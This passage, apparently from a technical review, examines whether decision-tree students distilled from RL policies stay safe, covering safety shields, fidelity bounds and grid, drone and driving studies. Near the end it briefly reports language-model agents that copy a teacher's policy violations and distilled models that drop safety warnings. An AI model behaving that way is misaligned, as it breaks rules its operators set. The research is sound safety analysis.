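Reading can also uncover faults in the task itself, such as the missing transaction costs behind Dispoto and colleagues' trading rule.

### Whose fault is it?

A fault in the student may come from the teacher or from the distillation. Qian and colleagues' single-leaf Ms. Pac-Man tree always chose the same action because its teacher did, whereas the missed ball in toy Pong was a fault introduced by distillation. We can tell the two apart by putting the teacher in the states where the student goes wrong, then checking whether it chooses the same action and whether it fails as it plays on.

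In an intermediate case, the teacher performs well but is hard to copy. Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, studied students with a separate tree for each action. A linear formula at each leaf predicts the teacher's Q-value, and the student takes the action with the highest prediction. On each of three tasks, they trained two networks to about the same score, then added random noise to each network's Q-values and measured how much it could tolerate before its score dropped. They call the network that tolerated more noise the more robust one. The ranges in the table cover students with four pruning settings.

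| Task and teacher | Teacher's score | Students' scores | Median error in Q-values | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, less robust | 500 | 15 to 19 | 1.1 to 3.3 | 21 |
| Cart-pole, more robust | 500 | 54 to 75 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 21 |
| MountainCar, less robust | −147 | −200 | 131 to 158 | −200 |
| MountainCar, more robust | −141 | −156 to −153 | 462 to 497 | −200 |
| Acrobot, less robust | −78 | −397 to −306 | 25 to 26 | −500 |
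| Acrobot, more robust | −75 | −352 to −247 | 21 to 22 | −500 |

On cart-pole and MountainCar, students of the less robust teacher did no better than random play, although that teacher scored about as well as the other. Yet on MountainCar, these students matched their teacher's predictions much more closely than the successful students matched theirs. This comparison is rough because some errors were larger than 100. The agent loses one point per step and future rewards were discounted with γ = 0.99, so no true Q-value can be below −100. Errors that large mean that the teacher's or the student's values were far off the real scale, perhaps by different amounts for the two teachers.

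Part of the result follows from how Green and Sheppard define robustness. A student's prediction errors act much like noise in the Q-values. If the teacher's best two actions have nearly equal values, a small error can make the student choose the wrong one, but such switches do little harm if the teacher tolerates noise. They also suggest that the failing students led play into states where the teacher had never learned a reliable policy, and propose training the teacher further in those states and then distilling it again.

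A student's failure can therefore be a sign that its teacher is fragile, even if the teacher never fails in its own test runs. The teacher may never enter the states that the student reaches, though, so the failure is not proof. The experiment also had only one pair of teachers per task, and on Acrobot the more robust teacher's students did clearly better at only two of the four pruning settings. Green and Sheppard argue that a student can stand in for its teacher only if the two behave similarly. None of the cart-pole students meets that standard, since the best scored 75 points and its teacher scored 500.

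### Trees that describe a safety shield

An engineer can also leave the network in control and restrict it with a shield, a program that runs alongside the policy and blocks actions that are too risky. Engineers compute the shield from a model of the environment, so its guarantee holds whatever action the network outputs, as long as the model is right. A shield is usually a table of the permitted actions for every state, which is about as hard to read as a network.

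Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use decision trees to describe the shield instead of the policy. They define the risk of an action as the probability that the system will break the safety rule within a set number of steps if it takes that action now and the safest actions afterwards. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. If the risk of every action in a state exceeds ε, the shield permits only the least risky one.

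Their explanation has three levels:

1. A tree sorts states into safe (every action is permitted), critical (some actions are too risky), dangerous (all actions are too risky) and unsafe (the system has already broken the rule).
2. For the states in one critical or dangerous leaf, a second tree gives the permitted actions.
3. For a blocked action, a diagram of possible futures shows how it leads to a violation.

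In one example, a car is 4 metres from an obstacle. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second tree permits only braking because the distance is below 5 metres. The diagram shows that if the car kept its speed, it would be 2 metres from the obstacle at the next step and would then collide even if it braked.

Rieder and colleagues measured the size of the shields and trees for a simulated motorway.

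| Motorway task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first-level tree | Average nodes in a second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

The first-level trees classify every state correctly, so they do not have the fidelity problem of a distilled tree. They are small partly because people supplied useful measurements, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle in the same lane. Splitting the explanation into levels helped most where the car could change speed. With three lanes and a fixed speed, the first-level tree is only one node smaller than the single tree. Someone who wants to know everything the shield permits also has to read all the second-level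 trees. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a user study to future work.

A shield keeps the original network, so there is no student policy that could earn less reward, but blocking actions can lower the network's own return. The trees explain why the car is not allowed to change lanes at a given moment, but not why the network selected that action or which permitted action it will take next. The method also requires a model with a finite list of states, and such a model of a real road would have to leave out a great deal.

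## Does agreement with the teacher predict safe behaviour?

A proof or a shield requires a model of the environment. Without one, an engineer may have only a fidelity score and the hope that a student that nearly always copies a safe teacher will be safe too. Simple arithmetic justifies this hope only when agreement is almost perfect, and few experiments have tested it.

### What a fidelity score guarantees

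A safety violation is entry into a state, or breach of a limit, that the designer has ruled out, such as a collision or an overloaded power line. Suppose that teacher and student are both deterministic, start in the same state and meet the same random events. Their runs are identical until they first choose different actions. If they disagree in a share e of the states on the teacher's runs, the chance that a run of T steps contains a disagreement is at most Te. Only those runs can end differently, so

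P(student violates) ≤ P(teacher violates) + Te

The bound on lost reward had a factor of T² because one mistake can lose a point of reward at every later step. The bound on the chance that a run contains a violation has only a factor of T, because a run counts as unsafe once, however many violations follow the first.

The bound still requires very high fidelity. To guarantee that the violation rate over 500 steps rises by at most one percentage point, e must be no more than 0.00002. This is a fidelity of 99.998 per cent, or an average of one disagreement in 100 episodes. At 99 per cent fidelity, the policies disagree five times per episode on average, so Te is 5. The bound is then uninformative, because a probability can never exceed 1.

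*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal) uses the same bound in the other direction, to carry a result about a tree over to its network. Its drones have a fidelity of 97.9 per cent and fly for 200 steps, which gives Te = 4.2, and Farooq and Iqbal call the bound vacuous. The 4.2 also counts only one drone's disagreements, so with five drones the total could be five times as large.

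The bound is too pessimistic when disagreements are concentrated in a few episodes. Suppose the policies disagree half the time in 2 per cent of episodes and never in the rest. Fidelity is then 99 per cent, and the student can add at most two percentage points to the violation rate. An engineer should therefore record the share of the teacher's episodes that contain any disagreement. This share is never larger than Te and may be far smaller.

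Engineers usually estimate e from a sample of states. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) computes it exactly for students written as lists of rules in an environment with finitely many states, so its bound on lost return is certain. But the bound applies only to a teacher that always takes its most probable action. A teacher that samples its actions from its probabilities is a different policy and may do better or worse.

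### Two invented students

Suppose that a teacher never crashes, that five of the 500 states in each of its episodes are critical, and that a wrong action in any of those five causes a crash. Both students in the table are invented.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements per teacher episode | 5, all in critical states | 25, all harmless |
| Fidelity | 99% | 95% |
| Te | 5 | 25 |
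| Episodes that end in a crash | 100% | 0% |

The student that always crashes ranks higher on both fidelity and the bound. This happens because every disagreement counts the same, which is also why fidelity can rank two students in the wrong order on reward. Student A is an extreme case, but distillation can make a tree more like it. A good teacher rarely gets into danger, so its recordings contain few critical states, and a tree with a size limit loses little accuracy by getting those few wrong.

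A student that copies its teacher perfectly (e = 0) has exactly the teacher's violation rate. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tests language-model agents that must treat some items as restricted. Students trained on the actions of a violation-prone teacher committed violations themselves, while students of another teacher were fully safe. The researchers therefore check the teacher before distilling it, and allow it at most 19 violations on 384 restricted training items.

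### The power-grid study

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled a controller for a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. When a line is overloaded, the controller can reroute power by moving equipment between busbars, the shared connection points inside a substation. It has 219 such actions. An episode ends when the grid fails or after 6,048 five-minute steps (three weeks).

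They trained a neural teacher for 200,000 steps, with a reward for keeping the grid running and leaving spare capacity on the lines. For distillation, they recorded only states in which at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit. They sampled three actions from the teacher's probabilities in each state, so the same state could appear with contradictory labels. They then fitted two students to the data, a tree with 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 larger trees and has 190,628 nodes in total.

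The tree chose the teacher's most probable action in 78.3 per cent of the test states, and the forest did so in 63.3 per cent. Top-3 agreement, a looser measure, was 99.9 per cent for the tree and 93.8 per cent for the forest. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the forest did worse because it averaged over the contradictory labels, while the smaller tree predicted the most common one. All these figures come from stressed states only, so they don't measure agreement when the grid is calm.

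The researchers then ran each controller on 100 new episodes, together with a baseline that never acts.

| Controller | Agreement with teacher | Mean reward | Mean steps survived | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 1,821 | 1,584 | 3 |
| Teacher | – | 4,530 | 3,884 | 37 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 5,584 | 4,728 | 59 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree agreed with the teacher far more often than the forest did, but the two had almost the same results. Over all 100 episodes, the forest survived two more steps in total than the tree. Both students kept the grid running to the end more often than the teacher did.

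The teacher mostly chose two of the 219 actions, which may explain why agreement mattered so little: a student mainly has to decide when to use each of them. The forest's extra disagreements may have occurred in states where either action works, or in states that its own runs never reach. Even the tree's 78.3 per cent agreement may be less impressive than it looks. In a diagram of the tree's top levels, a single group holds 89.6 per cent of the samples and is labelled with one action. If the tree takes that action throughout the group, and the test states are similar, always taking it would match the teacher in at least 68 per cent of states, which is more often than the forest did.

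Survival is only one part of safety. In one episode the tree lasted the full three weeks but briefly loaded a line above 1.2 times its limit. The simulator tolerates short overloads, so Dmitruka and Freivalds treat this as a reduced safety margin rather than a failure. They plot line loadings for three episodes and do not count overloads, so it is unclear whether the students overload lines more or less often than the teacher.

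The students also rely on different information from the teacher. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of each measurement to see how much each policy depended on it. The teacher depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the students depended mainly on which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to. A student might therefore respond the same way to two grids with the same connections, even if different lines were overloaded. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that such rules may generalise poorly, and a fidelity test on states like those in the training data would probably miss the problem.

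The teacher was also under-trained. At the end of training, its choice of action was still about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely actions, and its value estimates explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in returns. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the students did better partly because they are deterministic. If the teacher sampled its actions during the test, as this explanation implies, the 78.3 per cent measures agreement with a different policy from the one tested. Disagreeing with a poor teacher can easily improve behaviour, so the study does not show that disagreeing with a good one would be harmless. Dmitruka and Freivalds do not consider the tree certified as safe, and would add action filters and a conservative fallback.

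### SILVER and ReShap

Two related studies report fidelity beside return, but neither counts violations. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extends SILVER, an earlier method for tasks with two actions. SILVER uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for a policy's output among the measurements it used. The extended method has four steps:

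1. Calculate the Shapley values for each recorded state.
2. Sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find the state closest to the boundary between them, and ask the teacher for its action there.
4. Fit a tree or a regression formula to these boundary states.

Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, so the student learns from only 36 examples. RoadRunner has 18 actions, which give 153 examples. With so few examples, it is not surprising that fidelity varied widely or that a student with high agreement could still play badly.

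ReShap, the later method of Qian and colleagues, instead trains the student on every recorded state. In RoadRunner, its trees achieved 98.9 and 102.7 per cent of their two teachers' returns. But its LunarLander students showed the same mismatch between fidelity and return, so tiny training sets are not the only cause.

In LunarLander, crashes would be a natural safety violation to count. Qian and colleagues attribute one linear student's very poor return to small errors that build up until the lander crashes, but they report returns, not the number of crashes. A low return could come from a few crashes or many clumsy landings.

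One of the RoadRunner teachers, like the Ms. Pac-Man teacher described earlier, took the same action in every recorded state, so its single-leaf tree had perfect fidelity. That score does not show whether the teacher's action is safe.

The SILVER study also asked 30 people with some training in reinforcement learning to watch pairs of clips of the original policy and the tree, and to rate their trust on a five-point scale. The researchers conclude that their method increases trust. But a few clips of ordinary play are unlikely to contain a rare failure, so a viewer could reasonably give a high rating to an unsafe policy.

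### Violations of teacher and student side by side

Farooq and Iqbal come closest to making the comparison an engineer would want. Their drones fly over a 20-by-20 grid and must capture three targets without colliding. They calculated the trees' results with a model checker, a program that computes the probability of an event from a formal model, and estimated the networks' results from 10,000 simulated episodes.

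| Outcome | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum distance kept throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| All targets captured in time | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The trees were slightly worse in every row. The safety differences are at most 0.6 percentage points, far below what the Te bound allows, although a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent means about 50 per cent more collisions. Some of the difference may come from the methods, because the model checker used an approximate model of how neighbouring drones behave and assumed that a tree sometimes takes a random action instead of the one it chose.

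Farooq and Iqbal also examined where the trees and networks disagreed. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred when a drone was within a distance of two of another drone, which they say explains why the safety results match so well. This is reassuring only if the drones spend more than 7 per cent of their time that close together, because otherwise the rate of disagreement is at least as high near other drones as elsewhere.

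In driving, a student policy can be safer than its teacher because it acts differently. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) uses DAgger to distil a small and a large driving policy. The students are not readable trees, but the paper reports failure rates for teachers and students in two test environments, CARLA and nuPlan. The large policy's neural student failed about as often as its teacher, with rates of 0.050 for the student and 0.052 for the teacher on CARLA, and 0.040 and 0.039 on nuPlan. The small policy's neural student failed more often than its teacher on nuPlan, at 0.205 against 0.181.

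For the small policy on CARLA, students trained with explicit safety constraints had a failure rate of 0.180, compared with the teacher's 0.245. A constraint can prevent a failure only by changing an action the teacher would have taken, so in states where this happens, lower fidelity makes the student safer. For the large policy, which already drove well, the constraints rarely made a difference.

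A student can also develop unwanted behaviour that neither its fidelity nor its success rate reveals. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree learned to balance a pendulum by imitating a network that applies smoothly varying forces. The tree's forces were close to the network's on recorded states, and it succeeded in all 50 test episodes of 1,000 steps. But in operation it switched rapidly between extreme forces. The reward did not penalise this switching, which could wear out the motor on a real machine. It would count as a violation only if the designer had set a limit on it.

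None of these studies tests whether fidelity predicts violations. A proper test would distil many students of differing fidelity from one teacher and count each student's violations. I know of no such study, though one may exist.

The drone study has some of the necessary data, from policies trained with three ways of exchanging messages. Their trees had fidelities of 97.9, 86.3 and 84.7 per cent, and satisfied 16, 14 and 13 of 18 required properties, respectively. The trees with higher fidelity satisfied more properties, but each had a different teacher, and only five of the 18 properties concern safety, while the rest concern progress and teamwork.

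For one kind of teacher, Farooq and Iqbal also varied the depth of the trees. Trees with 15 and 20 levels had fidelities of 97.9 and 98.3 per cent, and both satisfied 16 properties. Shallower trees had lower fidelities, 91.2 per cent with ten levels and 95.4 per cent with 12. Farooq and Iqbal give no property results for these shallower trees, so this comparison does not show whether safety declines along with fidelity.

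### Fidelity as a screen

Fidelity is easy to measure. The engineer needs a recording and the teacher, but no simulator or advance list of everything that might go wrong. If a neural controller has run a chemical plant for years without an accident, a student that agrees with it closely has probably kept some precautions that nobody wrote down, whereas a violation count covers only the violations that somebody defined.

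Return cannot replace fidelity in predicting safe behaviour. Dahlin and colleagues point out that a controller's performance does not show how closely it matches its teacher. A student that earns the same return as its teacher by acting differently has no record of safe operation.

The states where the student and teacher disagree are more useful for judging safety than the fidelity percentage. A fidelity of 99 per cent on 10,000 test states leaves 100 disagreements, and an engineer with a simulator can start the student in each of those states and see whether a violation follows.

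But a higher score does not always mean a better student. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* considers training a student to take each action in each state as often as the teacher does. A student that did this perfectly would be identical to the teacher. A readable student usually cannot, and the paper argues that getting closer to this goal does not steadily improve either fidelity or expected return. There is no obvious reason to expect safety to improve more steadily. A low score is a reason to investigate a student, but it does not prove that the student is unsafe. The power-grid forest had a fidelity of 63.3 per cent and kept the grid running longer than its teacher did.

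### Other measures of safety

#### Agreement weighted by criticality

A simple improvement is to give each state a weight w(s) that reflects how much harm a wrong action could do there:

weighted fidelity = Σ w(s) 1[π(s) = π*(s)] / Σ w(s)

If critical states have a weight of 100 and all others a weight of 1, the invented student A scores 49.7 per cent and student B 97.5 per cent, so student B, the safe one, now ranks first.

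VIPER's weights could serve here, but they measure lost reward. If the reward hardly penalises a violation, the weights will be small in the states that matter most for safety. The advantage that Li and colleagues use has the same limitation.

Weights based on the probability of a violation would avoid this. Let C(s) be the probability that a violation follows if the teacher acts from state s onwards, and C(s,a) the same probability if the agent takes action a first. (Both also depend on how many steps remain.) If each run stops at its first violation, the performance difference lemma gives

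P(student violates) − P(teacher violates) = Σ E[ C(s_t, π(s_t)) − C(s_t) ]

where the sum runs over the student's own run. A harmless disagreement adds nothing to this sum, and a fatal one can add up to 1. Unlike Te, the sum is the exact difference in violation rates. It is difficult to use because a good teacher rarely commits violations, so there are few examples from which to estimate C.

#### Violations on the student's own runs

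Engineers who have a simulator can avoid these estimates by running the student and counting its violations. If 300 independent episodes contain no violations, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent of episodes. To lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000 episodes without a violation. The 50 successful pendulum episodes support only a limit of about 6 per cent.

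To support a 1 per cent limit on violations through agreement, the engineer would need 300 of the teacher's episodes with no disagreements, and a teacher with no violations. Counting violations directly therefore takes no more work when a simulator is available, and harmless disagreements do not count against the policy.

Violations need to be counted separately because a successful policy can still be unsafe, even when it was not trained to copy another policy. *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021) checked several safety properties on the most successful neural policies from each training run. For one algorithm and one property, the average violation rate was 9.3 in one run, 5.3 in another and zero in a third. The researchers conclude that violations and success are not necessarily related.

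Counting failures has two main limits. First, very rare failures take enormous samples to detect. The cart-pole tree that failed from 12 of 100 million starts would have to run for about 25 million episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once. Second, the count applies only to the starting conditions tested. Farooq and Iqbal place their drones at random, and warn that clustered starts could give different results.

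#### Searching for the worst case

A deliberate search finds rare failures more efficiently than random episodes do. A solver found the fault in Bastani and colleagues' toy Pong tree, which had played its test games perfectly. The aquatic navigation researchers also used their search results to prevent violations. Their search produces a list of regions where the policy would break a rule. The robot makes ten decisions a second and can look through the whole list in less than 0.09 seconds, so it can check each decision against the list before acting.

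A worst-case search shows that a violation is possible, but not how likely it is. A model checker can calculate that probability, but the result is only as accurate as the model it uses. Farooq and Iqbal propose to replace each estimated probability in their model with a range that allows for sampling error, and to report the worst result within those ranges. They expect this to raise the collision figure from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent, which would still meet their limit of 1 per cent.

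### Similar wording and similar safety decisions

In language models, too, general resemblance and safety-relevant resemblance need separate measures. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, trained a small language model on a larger one's answers. As the number of randomly selected training answers rose from 500 to 4,000, the similarity in meaning between the two models' answers rose steadily from 0.834 to 0.863, out of a maximum of 1. Their agreement on whether to refuse a request did not improve steadily. It was 0.861 with 500 answers, 0.878 with 1,000, 0.864 with 2,000 and 0.876 with 4,000.

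Hasan argues that safety decisions need their own measure, because a student can keep the main point of an answer and leave out the warning. Refusal agreement is one such measure, but it compares the student only with its teacher. A student would get a perfect score if it answered every dangerous request its teacher answered and refused the rest.
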